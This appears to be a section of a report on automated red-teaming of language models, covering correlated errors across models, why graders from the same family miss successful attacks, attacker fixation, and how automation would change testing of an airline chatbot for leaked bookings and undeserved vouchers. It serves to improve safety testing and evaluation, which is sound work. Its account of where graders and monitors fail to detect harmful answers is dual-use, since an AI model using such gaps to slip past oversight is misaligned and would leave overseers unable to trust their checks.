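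The pattern extends beyond ordinary language models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident mistakes of a grader with a different design. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, but these correlations include bad luck as well as shared mistakes. When an event with only a 20% chance happens, every good forecaster errs in the same direction.

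Shared errors do more damage when models vote than when they search. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models did worse than the best single model, yet on nearly every question at least one of them was right. Kohli's results on the 1,000 pairs followed a similar pattern:

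| Test | Best single model wrong | Majority vote wrong | Every model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law, 15 models | 9.5% | 15.7% | 1.6% |
| Pairs of statements, 9 models | 28.2% | 28.0% | 5.1% |

The last column is the one that applies to attackers, since a red team needs only one member to find a flaw. If finding attacks resembles answering these questions, adding different models to an automated red team would catch many flaws that its best model missed. This works only if something can recognise the successful attempt, and the graders in these studies had no reliable way to tell which of them was right.

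### Attackers and graders from the same family

GPT-Red offers a partial test of whether an attacker shares its target's blind spots. It started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and still found working attacks on GPT-5.5 and the earlier models it faced, so their common origin did not hide all their weaknesses. An attacker can see how the target responds, so it can stumble on a weakness it would not have predicted. But the results do not show what GPT-Red missed. To find out, OpenAI would need to compare the flaws it found with those found by an equally capable attacker built from another company's model.

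Automated attackers can also become fixated, as expert chess players do when they see a familiar solution first. In early experiments at OpenAI, attackers trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, because training rewarded any attack that worked. Training against several defenders with different strengths made the attacks more varied. In one experiment with nine defenders, attacks designed for one did not always work on the others. Working on several companies' models might similarly help human testers vary their attacks.

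Shared blind spots are more dangerous in a grader. If the target does not treat an answer as harmful, a grader from the same family may not either, and the log will then record a successful attack as a failure. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models used as graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company.

Buying a grader from another company may not solve the problem. Hossain's team found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from one company did. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones was much lower, at about 0.07.

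Suppose two graders each miss 30 of 100 harmful answers. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same nine answers. With a correlation of 0.56, both would miss about 21, and with 0.07, about 10. In practice, the small models also made more mistakes, which would cancel some of the benefit of a lower correlation and cause more false alarms.

Ordinary code avoids the problem when it can check success as a matter of fact, such as whether a secret number appeared in the answer. OpenAI used such checks for some of GPT-Red's training. For disputed harms, people could grade a random sample of the attempts that the machine grader marked as failures. Sampling only the attempts marked as successes would not reveal the successful attacks it missed.

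### What a program would change for the airline

If the airline's testers were unlucky in their 400 attempts to get a stranger's booking, a program could soon make enough attempts to succeed. If they failed because their attempts were too similar, the program would need to vary its approach more than they did. For more variety, the developer could start the program several times from different examples, or use attackers built from several models.

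A program given the testers' two goals might obtain an undeserved voucher but record the attempt as a failure, because its scorer checks only for those goals. Before testing, the developer could ask a model and some ticket agents what customers might try to get from the system. It could then add vouchers to the goals and have the scorer check the airline's records as well as the conversation.

Automation would make no difference to the insults, which a tester had already reported.

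Programs could also take over repetitive or upsetting work, such as provoking a model into hundreds of insults. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that automation may leave people fewer opportunities to develop expertise. The airline could have two testers keep attacking by hand, without seeing the program's results, and record which of their findings the program missed.
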